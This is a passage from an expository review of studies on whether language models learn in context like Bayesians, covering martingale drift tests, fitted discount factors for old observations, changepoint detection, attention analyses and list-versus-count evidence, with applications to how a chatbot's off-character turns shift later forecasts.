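- coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads;
- draws from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1;
- patient records for an invented disease, which 30% of patients without a fever had and 70% of patients with one.

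The prompts stated that the observations were independent and identically distributed, so a model had no grounds for assuming that the coin might have changed. For coin flips and draws from a normal distribution, a model was given 20, 50 or 100 observations and then generated half or twice that number of new ones, 200 times.

Falck and colleagues measured drift with two statistics. T₁ is the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. T₂ is the average of (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ, which checks whether an observation predicts the next one better than it predicts a later one. T₂ is positive for a rule in which an observation's influence fades over later flips, but the smoothing rule passes this check too, because its forecast is the same for every later flip. They compared both statistics with the 95% range that a Bayesian model produced under the same procedure.

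On coin flips, most models stayed within the range when they had seen 50 flips and generated 25. GPT-4 was the main exception. Models failed more often when they generated 100 flips. When the open models saw 100 flips and generated 1,000, their forecasts kept drifting towards 1.

A model can fail the test with only a small drift. For a fair coin, chance alone gives T₁ a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points over 200 continuations of 100 flips, so a drift of 1.4 points is enough to fail. With 25 flips, the threshold is about 2.8 points. The longer test's greater sensitivity may therefore explain some of the contrast between short and long continuations. Long continuations also give a model more chances to stray from the task. A model with a 1% chance of straying at each flip will have done so in 63% of continuations by the hundredth flip. Falck and colleagues removed outlying continuations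 for this reason.

The bell-curve results are harder to reconcile with Bayesian learning. With a true mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 generated draws, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the martingale test. GPT-3.5's draws had a variance of 0.71, but a Bayesian's must exceed 1 because uncertainty about the mean adds to the known variance of 1. In the disease experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fell outside the Bayesian range.

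GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested that had been trained to follow instructions, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training may have made them less Bayesian. Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-3 model on similar coin and disease data brought it closer to the martingale property, but it still failed some checks.

### Whether uncertainty shrinks

A third statistic, T₃, measures how much the continuations differ. Falck and colleagues estimated the coin's rate of heads from the generated flips in each continuation, then took the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these estimates. For a Bayesian, this spread shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observed flips, so four times as many flips should halve it.

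This check can detect the recency bias that T₁ and T₂ miss. Under the smoothing rule, the spread depends only on the current forecast and the length of the continuation, so if those are the same, the spread is as wide after 200 flips as after ten.

With a fair coin, uncertainty shrank at fairly close to the Bayesian rate in the largest GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, but too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips. A strong prior near the coin's true probability could explain the overconfidence, but it would also make the spread too small after many flips, when it was actually too large. Discounting old flips would produce the slow shrinkage, but so could other inefficiencies, and T₃ cannot distinguish between them.

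### Drift in question answering

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same question repeatedly in one context, and its probabilities for the options were read directly. On a question from a commonsense test, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers, then levelled off. Starting the context with five separately sampled answers removed most of the drift.

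Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. A stable average is even weaker evidence against recency bias, because the smoothing rule's average is stable from the first flip.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related check to reasoning. It measures whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will move after further reasoning or evidence. A Bayesian's initial belief should not predict this. A positive score means that the model's belief tends to move further toward whatever it already favoured, as it does under the exaggerating rule in the table.

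### The reply that models are Bayesian on average

Chlon and colleagues accept that transformers, the networks behind these models, violate the martingale property, but they deny that this makes in-context learning un-Bayesian. A transformer receives positional encodings, which mark each token's position, so its predictions can depend on order even when the data are exchangeable. They think the fair test is how well a model predicts when one averages over orderings.

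The premise is a little too strong, because positional encodings let a model respond to order without forcing it to. A network could learn to ignore position when it reads coin flips. The first version of the paper also treated the martingale property as equivalent to giving the same forecast for every ordering, but the table above shows that neither implies the other. Smoothing has the martingale property but depends on order, while exaggeration ignores order but lacks the martingale property.

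That version, from July 2025, contained several theorems about binary sequences with a fixed, unknown rate. One stated that the martingale violation shrinks in proportion to log n/n as the context length n grows. Another stated that encoding n observations with a transformer trained on such sequences takes, averaged over orderings, at most about √(n log n) more bits than the theoretical minimum. A third stated that the transformer's forecasts differ from a Bayesian's by an error proportional to 1/n. These results assume that small changes in the input change the output only to a limited extent, and that the network can learn to count zeros and ones.

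Torrielli (2025), in *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)*, argued that the proofs do not support these claims. The original paper's central equation states that the shortest description of the data is longer on average when the ordering is given than when it is not. But extra information can lengthen the shortest description by at most a constant. The log n/n law relies on a combinatorial step that the original paper asserts without connecting it to the rest of the proof.

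Torrielli's objection to the measurements is just as serious. Chlon and colleagues gave GPT-3 balanced sequences of up to 198 zeros and ones, and measured how much its log-probability for the next symbol changed when it saw one more symbol first. They took the absolute value, so upward and downward changes could not cancel. A perfect Bayesian would also have a positive score, because each observation should change the forecast. With a uniform prior, the score would be about 0.09 at the tenth symbol and 0.01 at the hundredth. The formula that Chlon and colleagues fitted to GPT-3 gives lower scores at those positions, about 0.04 and 0.004, so they are not evidence of a violation.

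The main result in a later version of the paper is better supported. If the data come from the Bayesian model, a predictor's expected extra log loss equals the sum of its divergences from the Bayesian forecast at each step. This identity needs no assumptions about transformers. It also holds for a model that always answers 50%, so only measurements can show that a language model comes close to the Bayesian forecast. The small gaps described earlier are good evidence that two Qwen2.5 models do so on sequences of zeros and ones.

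The later version keeps the argument about positional encodings as an illustration. If a forecast depends on the average of the positional signals, with every observation weighted equally, differences between orderings shrink roughly with the square root of the context's length. Recency bias violates the assumption of equal weights. If a model relies mainly on the last ten turns, a longer context does not shrink these differences in the same way.

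### One conversation has one order

A model's forecast can be close to the Bayesian one when averaged over orderings and still be far from it in a single conversation. For example, a chatbot might have a 30% chance of an off-character turn immediately after another one and a 3% chance otherwise. Only 2.4% of the possible orderings of 200 good turns and 5 off-character ones end with an off-character turn, so the average forecast of an off-character next turn is 3.7%, not far from the 2.9% that a uniform prior gives. But a user who has just received an off-character reply faces a 30% chance of another.

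The later version of Chlon and colleagues' paper bounds how much a model's forecasts can vary with ordering when its average loss is good. The mean squared difference between the forecasts from two random orderings is at most twice the expected divergence, in nats, from the Bayesian forecast. For the two Qwen2.5 models, the bound allows typical differences of up to 17 and 12 percentage points. The actual differences may be much smaller, but the average loss cannot establish whether they are.

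Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observed data for every continuation, so their drift tests have a similar weakness, in that the results average over the order of the input. Reshuffling would nearly hide the problem in the chatbot above, because the average forecast would rise only from 3.7% to 4.1% over the continuation. If the off-character turn were always last, the average forecast would fall from 30% to 11% in one step.

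The reshuffling also weakens Chlon and colleagues' defence. If order effects in the input cancelled out, averaging over input orders should have removed the drift they caused, yet the models still failed. This does not fully refute the defence, because the generated observations stayed in the order the model produced them, but it does mean that "Bayesian on average" has to be shown for each model and task.

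### Permutation averaging

If order should not matter, one remedy is to enforce this from outside. Permutation averaging puts the same examples in k random orders, asks the model for a forecast each time and averages the results:

averaged forecast = (1/k) × Σ p(answer | examples in order j), for j = 1 to k.

When forecasts are averaged over different example orders, no example benefits consistently from coming last. In Chlon and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, the standard deviation of the averaged forecast fell almost in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of orders, so averaging 20 orders cut it to about a quarter. Averaging also reduces the extra log loss from using one arbitrary order, although some single orders may still do better than the average by chance.

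The measured gains from averaging over orders vary. On multiple-choice questions derived from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, averaging over eight orders reduced log loss from 1.542 to 1.495 nats but left accuracy at about 43%. On 1,200 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 70.1%. When models answered questions from several pieces of evidence, the gain from averaging over the order of the evidence was 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging mainly makes forecasts less overconfident. It cannot remove a bias that appears in every order, such as a preference for a common label.

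The amount of computation grows with k because the model has to process the whole context once for each order. With 20 orders, the model processes a million tokens for a 50,000-token conversation before the reply begins. Reordering also prevents the model from reusing most of the computation it stored for earlier turns.

Averaging over orders may be worthwhile for labelled film reviews, since each review means the same in any position. In a dialogue, the meaning of a turn often depends on what came before it. A reply such as "I've corrected that" makes sense only after the mistake, and an apology means something different if it comes before the offence. Keeping each request with its reply solves only part of the problem, because later requests refer to earlier replies. Log loss alone is a poor guide in such cases. On a navigation task where order carries meaning, Chlon and colleagues found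 that averaging 16 orders reduced log loss from 1.86 to 1.47 nats, while accuracy fell from 65.0% to 64.4%.

Averaging over shuffled orders can also discard the most important evidence. Shuffling removes the difference between five off-character turns scattered among 200 good ones, which suggest a persona that occasionally slips, and five in a row at the end, which may mean that something has changed.

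## Coin flips and dice: how quickly models discount old observations

Reordering and drift tests can show that a model is not updating like a Bayesian who ignores order, but they don't measure how much less an old observation counts than a new one. Two studies from 2025 estimated this with a discount factor, γ, which ranges from 0 to 1. Each time a new observation arrives, the weight of every old one is multiplied by γ. When γ is 1, old observations keep their full weight. When it is 0.5, a coin flip counts half as much one flip later and a quarter as much two flips later.

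### Coin prompts

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They took the models' probabilities for "heads" and "tails" and rescaled them to add up to one. Most of the models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models matched the stated figure somewhat better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

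Flips in the prompt influenced the models more than descriptions of the coin did. Three flips brought the models' probabilities noticeably closer to the coin's true rate, though even 100 did not close the gap. Larger models were no better at using the flips. In the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters), the largest model was mostly worse than the smaller ones.

To observe how models update, Gupta and colleagues generated sequences of 100 coin flips, with a 75% chance of heads for the first 50 and 25% for the last 50. A Bayesian who ignores order and starts from a uniform prior would finish with an estimate near 50%, because about half the flips are heads. The models' estimates moved towards 25% faster than this Bayesian's would.

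### The fitted discount factors

The discounted filter that Gupta and colleagues fitted to these forecasts keeps two running counts, α for heads and β for tails:

after heads: α ← γα + 1, β ← γβ

after tails: α ← γα, β ← γβ + 1

forecast of heads = α / (α + β)

When both counts start at 1, the filter is the uniform-prior rule from the earlier examples if γ = 1 and the smoothing rule from the martingale comparison if γ = 0.5. It has the martingale property for every γ, so a drift test would not detect this kind of forgetting, however severe.

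For each model, they looked for the γ that brought the filter closest to the model's own forecasts:

| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Gupta and colleagues remark that instruction-tuned models generally have much lower factors. That holds for Gemma and Llama, but in the table's only other pair, Mistral, the factor rises from 0.69 to 0.91 with instruction tuning. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model may come from the prompt format, since only the instruction-tuned models were given a request to flip a coin, with the flips placed in the model's own reply.

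The paper's summary attributes most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updates, which is hard to reconcile with the table. In a filter with γ = 0.47, the starting counts keep only about 2% of their weight after five flips, so an initial preference for heads cannot explain much of what happens later. A γ that low is also a large departure from updating that ignores the order of the flips.

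Because the fit has only one adjustable number, other faults can also look like forgetting. A low γ makes forecasts extreme as well as forgetful, since the last two or three flips largely determine them. A model that remembered every flip but exaggerated the evidence might therefore also be assigned a γ below 1. Gupta and colleagues report that the filter matched some models almost perfectly, so this is less of a concern for those models.

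### Dice and bell curves

*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) extended the method to a loaded die and a bell curve. Each sequence again had 100 observations. At the 51st, the die's favoured face changed, or the bell curve's mean jumped from 2 to −2. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, each with and without instruction tuning.

Their filter forgets in a slightly different way. Before each update, it raises the whole probability distribution over the hidden rate to the power γ and rescales it:

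tempered belief(θ) ∝ [previous belief(θ)]^γ.

For a coin with a uniform prior, this discounts the observed flips but leaves the prior unchanged, because a flat distribution stays flat when raised to a power. It is the earlier "fading data" rule, which fails a drift test that the first filter passes.

Every fitted γ was below 1. Zhang and colleagues also report lower values after instruction tuning, apparently even for Mistral, which was an exception on coin flips. If so, γ depends on the task as well as the model, and the 0.91 from coin flips is not a fixed property of Mistral-7B-Instruct.

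They then divided the error into two parts: the gap between the model and its best-fitting filter, and the gap between that filter and the true probabilities. The first was typically less than 13% of the total, so they conclude that the models are proficient discounted updaters. But the second gap is bound to be large in this experiment, because any learner is badly wrong at the start, before it has seen much, and again just after the change. A small share of a large total does not show that the filter describes the model well. A better test would compare the filter's fit with that of rival explanations, such as a Bayesian who expects changes.

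### What a long good record is worth

Suppose a model treated the turns of a conversation as Gupta and colleagues' filter treats coin flips. Let α count off-character turns and β good ones. During a long run of good turns, β approaches

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

and α shrinks to nothing. With γ = 0.88, the limit is 8.3. A good record of 200 turns then counts for no more than 8.3 new ones, and neither does a record of 200,000. (This is a ceiling on the record's evidence weight, w, the number of new observations that a belief is worth.)

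Now m off-character turns arrive in a row. Each multiplies β by γ, so β falls to γ^m / (1 − γ). Meanwhile α rises to 1 + γ + … + γ^(m−1), which equals (1 − γ^m) / (1 − γ). The two still add up to 1 / (1 − γ), so the chance of another off-character turn is

α / (α + β) = 1 − γ^m.

The length of the good run has dropped out.

| γ | Most that a good record can count for | Forecast after 1 off-character turn | Forecast after 5 | Turns needed to pass 50% |
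|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1.4 turns | 69% | 99.7% | 1 |
| 0.47 | 1.9 turns | 53% | 98% | 1 |
| 0.69 | 3.2 turns | 31% | 84% | 2 |
| 0.88 | 8.3 turns | 12% | 47% | 6 |
| 0.91 | 11.1 turns | 9% | 38% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 turns | 1% | 5% | 69 |

After 200 good turns and then 5 off-character ones, the order-blind forecast of another off-character turn was 2.9%, but with γ = 0.88 it is 47%. To keep the forecast below 3% after the five turns, a model would need a γ of about 0.994, well above any value in the coin experiment. Tempering the belief, as Zhang and colleagues do, barely changes the forecast at that point, which is 48% with a uniform prior and γ = 0.88. But it also gives a forecast of 10% before any of the five turns, because the prior never fades.

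The model forgets bad turns as well as good ones, so new good turns can quickly undo their effect. At γ = 0.88, 22 good turns in a row bring the forecast from 47% back below 3%. But a model writing its own turns has to produce those 22 itself. As with the smoothing rule, a model that started at 47% and continued from its own output would get stuck in bad behaviour in 47% of conversations.

Discounting has an even stronger effect when there are only two candidate personas. Take again the good persona that slips on 0.1% of turns and the bad one that slips on 5%. Raising a belief about two personas to the power γ multiplies its log-odds by γ, so the sum becomes

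new log-odds = γ × old log-odds + evidence from the latest turn.

Each good turn adds only about 0.05 nats of evidence for the good persona. Without discounting, 200 good turns add up to 10.1 nats, but with γ = 0.88 the total never exceeds 0.42. A single slip, worth 3.9 nats, then raises the probability of the bad persona to 97%, compared with 0.2% without discounting. Forgetting weakens evidence most when it arrives in many small pieces, as evidence of good behaviour does.

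Applying these discount factors to conversations is a long extrapolation. They come from small models reading lists of one-word outcomes, while a turn in a real conversation can run to hundreds of words, and neither study fitted γ to conversations. The calculation does show that even slight forgetting, with a γ of 0.88, would make the length of a good record almost irrelevant after the first few dozen turns.

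### The changepoint defence

Both studies fitted γ to sequences whose underlying probabilities changed halfway through. Forgetting is useful there, because the first 50 flips are a poor guide to the last 50. A model that discounts them may be reasoning correctly if it assumes the coin can change.

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) derives the exact Bayesian forecast for such a world. The method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run either grows by one or ends, and the probability that it ends is called the hazard rate. The method makes a forecast for every possible run length, using only the observations since that change, then averages the forecasts, giving more weight to run lengths that predicted the data well. Exact Bayesian inference therefore gives little weight to observations from before a probable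 change.

Such a Bayesian can react more sharply to recent events than any of the models in the table with longer memories. Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of the rate of off-character turns jumping to a new value, drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. After 200 good turns and then 5 off-character ones, the exact Bayesian calculation gives about an 83% chance that the next turn will also be off-character, while the filter with γ = 0.88 gives 47%.

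The position of the five turns accounts for this. If the rate never changed, all of the roughly 2.9 billion ways to place 5 off-character turns among 205 would be equally probable, and only one of them puts all five at the end. The sequence is therefore about 490 million times as probable if the rate changed just before those five turns as it is if the rate never changed. This ratio is so large that the forecast would still be about 83% even if the chance of a change were one in a million per turn.

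A γ below 1 is therefore evidence against exchangeability, not against Bayes' rule. Exponential forgetting may even approximate the right answer well. *Instability and Information* (2015) describes a Bayesian model of how people respond faster to events that continue a recent pattern. In that model, the hidden rate can change from trial to trial, and exponentially weighting past observations comes close to the optimal forecast.

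A low γ makes the forecast wobble with every flip, while a high γ makes it lag after the change. By a rough calculation, over the 100 flips, wobbling adds 50(1 − γ)/(1 + γ) nats of log loss and lagging adds 0.55/(1 − γ²). The sum is smallest near γ = 0.9, so a constant factor of about that size would have predicted the flips best. Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-2 and the instruction-tuned Mistral are close to it, with factors from 0.88 to 0.91. The discounting is much harder to defend in the models between 0.31 and 0.49, which forget far faster than is best even for this sequence.

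A γ of 0.9 is the best choice only in hindsight. At the 40th flip nothing had changed yet, so a model that was already discounting heavily must have started with a prior expectation of change. That expectation may be sensible for text in general, where topics and speakers often shift, but it is less obviously sensible for a coin, whose bias people do not usually expect to change. Fitting γ to the first 50 flips alone would have helped to show whether the models discounted heavily before the change, but neither study reports such a fit.

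### Constant forgetting or detection of change

A filter with a constant γ gives each new observation the same share of the forecast, 12% at γ = 0.88, however surprising it is. By contrast, a Bayesian who expects changepoints grows steadily more confident during a stable run and abandons the old data only when something unlikely happens.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found signs of the second pattern. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, then switched the mean to 700. After 100 new numbers, a Bayesian who assumed a fixed distribution would estimate the mean at only about 336. The model's forecasts moved to the new mean far sooner. They also spread out just after the switch and took about 300 tokens to narrow again, as expected from a learner that had lost confidence in its old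 data.

When the sequence switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster at later switches. A Bayesian learning how often changes occur would do the same, but a filter with a fixed γ could not. Sarfati and colleagues call this early evidence, and it comes from one very small model, but it suggests that a single discount factor per model is too simple. The model also needed about 100 numbers to settle on the first distribution, whereas with a memory of about eight observations it would have stopped improving much sooner.

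Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the change in a model's internal states. They recorded the state at each of the 100 steps and used an algorithm to sort the states into two groups, without giving it any information about the change. The groups matched the periods before and after the change almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence for change detection than it looks, because a model whose state reflected only the last few observations would produce much the same groups.

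Expecting change does not always justify a strong reaction to surprise. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people learned more from more surprising observations when surprises tended to mark a lasting change, and less from them when surprises were one-off outliers. A rude reply from a usually polite chatbot could mark a change of persona, in which case the model should give up the old record, or it could be a lapse, in which case the model should largely disregard the reply. The changepoint defence therefore works only for a model that has grounds to expect lasting changes.

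### Sequences that do not change

If a coin's bias cannot change, a model has no good reason to discount old flips. Gupta and colleagues' experiments with such coins offer some indirect evidence on whether models do so anyway. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B predicted a coin better as the number of flips in the prompt grew. Under its fitted factor of 0.47, the latest three flips would carry about 90% of the weight, and adding flips beyond the first few would hardly have helped. The model therefore seems to remember more when the coin stays the same, which supports the changepoint defence. However, Falck and colleagues found that uncertainty shrank slowly on unchanging coins, which is compatible with some forgetting.

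Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, fitted a memory curve directly to a game in which the player has to identify the one biased button out of four. The biased button lights up red 90% of the time, and the others light up red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, sees a red or green result each time, and then names the biased one. The biased button stays the same throughout a game, so early and late results should get equal weight.

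Their model of the player multiplies the evidence from each earlier round by exp(−β × rounds elapsed). When β is positive, this discounts old evidence by a factor of γ = e^(−β) per round, so a γ of 0.88 corresponds to a β of about 0.13. A negative β describes a stubborn player, whose early evidence outweighs later evidence. The best performers, both human and artificial, had β values near zero. Weak models often had values far from zero, some positive and some negative, but the estimates are unreliable for models that played almost at random.

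Letting a model reason at length before answering generally moved β towards zero. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then favoured A. The open model gpt-oss-20b switched to A when it reasoned at length, but stayed with C when it reasoned only briefly. Staying with C showed primacy bias, which is giving evidence extra weight because it comes early.

Fifteen rounds are too few to rule out slow forgetting. With γ = 0.97, the first result in a 15-round game would keep 65% of its weight at the end, which is hard to distinguish from perfect memory. But with the same factor, a record of any length would count for no more than 33 fully weighted turns, and five off-character turns would raise the forecast to 14%.

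*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) provides the clearest case of recency bias on an unchanging task. The researchers showed seven models a series of letters, one per conversational turn, then asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They told the models to count, so every occurrence should matter equally, and a belief that the source was changing could not justify weighting some more than others. The seven included Qwen3.5-9B and two Gemma-4 models, and none used more than 12 billion parameters per token.

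Xue and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each position instead of fitting γ, by regressing the model's final preference on the letters. When the models answered directly, the last few letters had by far the most influence. The first letter had a little, and most of the others had almost none. An exponential curve would capture the rise at the end but miss the small peak at the start. In most conditions, the direct answers also gave the correct letter no more probability than a guess would, so the models seem to have barely used the early letters, rather than discounted them as less relevant.

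When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they weighted all 40 positions nearly equally, typically by going back through the letters and keeping a count. When they played ten games in one conversation without reasoning, with feedback on whether each answer was right, they grew more confident and less accurate, and their recency bias increased.

This result limits the changepoint defence, because these models favoured recent evidence on a task where they had no reason to. It also suggests that the bias comes more from answering quickly than from the models themselves. It is less clear whether reasoning would keep a model from discounting its own record of good conduct. A model that reasons about letters has been instructed to count them, but in an ordinary conversation it has no instruction to tally its own earlier conduct.

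### The dispute over attention

If models discount old observations, their attention to earlier tokens is the obvious possible cause, but the two studies that fitted γ reach different conclusions about its role.

Gupta and colleagues built sequences whose middle flips came from one coin and whose outer flips came from another. They measured how much the model attended to each segment and how far its estimate was from the centre of the Bayesian posterior. The two were essentially uncorrelated, with coefficients of 0.02 and −0.03. The model attended relatively more to flips that were likely to shift the final answer, but this did not improve the answer.

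Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B on the die task. The more the model's last layer attended to past rolls, the closer its forecast came to the fitted filter. They call attention a primary modulator of inference quality, but in their introduction they list the finding that inference quality is decoupled from the raw size of attention scores. The two statements cannot both describe the same result, and the paper does not reconcile them.

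The −0.85 correlation may be due in large part to comparing successive steps of a sequence. At the first steps, the model has few past rolls to attend to, and its forecasts still reflect its prior. Later it has many rolls, and its forecasts have had time to settle. Attention to the past would then rise while the error fell, even if neither affected the other. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing complete sequences of 100 flips. Their near-zero correlations are therefore easier to trust, even though they measure the model against a Bayesian with perfect memory, which their own fits show to be the wrong standard for these models.

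The letter-counting experiment gives another reason for caution about inferring weights from attention. When the model answered directly, attention at the final step was concentrated on the last letter and, more weakly, the first, much like the weights. When it reasoned first, the weights were nearly equal, but attention to the original letters was still concentrated at the two ends. By the final step, the model could use the counts it had written down, so it no longer needed the letters. A later token can carry information from many earlier ones, and attention at the final step does not show how much each contributed.

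## The same 64 observations given as a list and as a count

A discount factor applies to observations that arrive one at a time, but evidence can also arrive as a count, such as a note that a coin landed heads 48 times in 64 flips. If order carries no information, a Bayesian would treat the note exactly like the full list of flips, because the numbers of heads and tails contain everything the list reveals about the coin's bias. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same evidence in both forms. Even when a model made the same forecast from both, it usually revised that forecast by different amounts after seeing more flips.

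### Content and weight

With a uniform prior, someone who has seen 1 head in 2 flips and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both give the next flip a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the first person's forecast for the following flip rises to 60% and the second person's only to 51%. Li and colleagues call the current forecast the content of a belief. The belief's weight, w, is the number of new observations it is worth.

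To measure w, they gave a model old evidence with a proportion π of heads, then added m new flips with a proportion κ of heads. Repeating this for different proportions, they fitted

forecast after the new flips = c + a·π + S·κ.

Here a is how much the old evidence still affects the forecast and S is how much the new flips affect it. The evidence weight is

w = m × a / S.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen 64 old flips and 16 new ones forecasts (1 + 64π + 16κ)/82. So a = 64/82, S = 16/82 and w = 16 × 64/16 = 64, the number of old flips. A model that shrinks all its forecasts towards 50% has the same w, because a and S shrink by the same factor.

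Forgetting lowers w. In a filter with a discount factor of 0.88, 64 old flips followed by 16 new ones would together carry only as much weight as about 2.4 average new flips.

### Nine open-weight models

The prompts described a coin with an "unknown fixed probability of heads" and independent tosses, so recency weighting cannot be defended as a response to a possible changepoint. The 64 old flips were given either as a list of Hs and Ts or as a sentence stating the counts. Sixteen new flips followed on a separate line, with 25% or 75% heads.

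Li and colleagues measured the models' forecasts in two ways. They recorded the probability a model gave to H as the next outcome, and they asked it to estimate either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the chance that the next toss would be heads. A Bayesian would answer all of these from the same belief. They could take both measurements from the six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which ran locally. The three models with 122 to 397 billion parameters ran through an online service that gave only stated estimates.

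The table shows what 64 observations were worth in those stated estimates. The right answer is 64 in every cell.

| Model | List, heads in 100 tosses | Summary, heads in 100 tosses | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
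| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

Every model undervalued the list, weighting its 64 observations as if there were only 20 to 53. The weight given to the count ranged from 9 to 151 observations. Larger models were no more accurate, with weights off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the six local models. When the question was about the next toss, the largest models treated the list and the count alike, but they undervalued both by half or more.

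Llama-3.1-8B gave the summary the weight of 65 observations, which is probably close to the correct 64 only by coincidence. On a related set of prompts, it gave a summary of 64 flips the weight of 52 observations and a summary of only 8 flips the weight of 71, so it was hardly using the stated number. Qwen3.8-27B overreacted to the stated number. When that number rose eightfold, the weight the model gave the summary rose fifteenfold.

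Some of these weights are averages over very different answers. After a summary and 16 new flips, 74% of Qwen3-235B's answers to the question about 100 tosses repeated the old proportion. Most of the rest used the new flips in some way. Its weight of 100 therefore combines two kinds of answer, and a user who asks once will get one or the other. Llama-3.1-8B's weight of 25 for a list is also unreliable, because the list hardly affected that estimate in the first place.

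In a simpler comparison that needs no fitted slopes, Li and colleagues picked lists and summaries of 64 flips for which a model's stated chances of heads were within two percentage points of each other. They then added the same 16 flips to each. In four of the six local models, the new flips moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary. In Qwen3-32B, they moved it equally far in both cases.

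*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a related effect in 20 models that chose between gambles, given either the odds or a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Conversational models chose very differently in the two cases, while models trained for mathematical reasoning changed only modestly. Some difference is reasonable, because 20 payoffs leave uncertainty about the odds that stating them removes. That reason doesn't apply to a list of flips and its counts, which leave the same uncertainty about the coin.

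### New flips on the old line and on a new line

The next-outcome forecasts resemble ordinary recency bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 64 flips had as much weight as 17 new flips, and the list's weight stopped growing at about 32 flips. In Qwen3-8B, a list had as much weight as 3 to 7 new flips, whatever its length. In Qwen3.8-27B, a list had as much weight as about a third of its length in new flips, or 21 for a list of 64.

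But extra weight for the latest flips should not depend on where the line breaks fall. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the same 16 flips to the end of the old line instead of starting a new one. The flips were still the last ones before the question, yet their effect on the forecast, S, nearly vanished:

| | S, new flips on a new line | S, new flips on the old line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.00 |
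| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Bayesian | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the 16 flips were on a new line, they counted for about two to four times as much as they should have. When they were on the old line, they had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3.8-27B's 0.18 is close to correct, but the model overweighted the old flips even more than before, so the old list counted as 111 observations instead of 64.

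No single discount factor can describe this behavior. There is also no good Bayesian reason for it, since the new line was labeled as new observations of the same coin and the coin's bias was fixed.

Models can also give the end of a line more weight than the beginning. In a variant of Gupta and colleagues' coin experiment, with 100 flips in one running sentence, the second half dominated. In Llama-3.1-8B, it affected the forecast more than the first half did, by 0.85. The prompt did not specify that the coin's bias was fixed, so some preference for the later flips is defensible. In another variant, with bare zeros and ones, new symbols influenced the forecast whether they were added to the existing line or placed on a new one. The same model can rely on the latest flips or ignore them, depending on how the text is laid out.

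Dividing the old flips into sections also changed their weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, 64 flips were worth 28 observations when they appeared as one headed session, but only 9 when split into eight. In Qwen3-8B, the weight fell from 4.3 with one session to about zero with four or more. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 10.6 with one session to between 17 and 19 with two or more. A chat transcript also has headed sections, one per turn, so these models might overweight its last section, but coin flips can't show whether they do.

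The form of the new evidence also matters. Sixteen further flips moved the stated estimate about twice as far when they were given as counts in a sentence as when they were written out. A model could therefore give too little weight to an old list partly because the new evidence came as a summary.

### Re-reading the text

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no running count of the evidence behind a belief. Each time a model answers, it re-estimates the proportion from the text it attends to, and the weight it gives the evidence depends on what it recovers from that text. A summary makes the proportion easy to find, so a model answering quickly can use it without taking the total into account.

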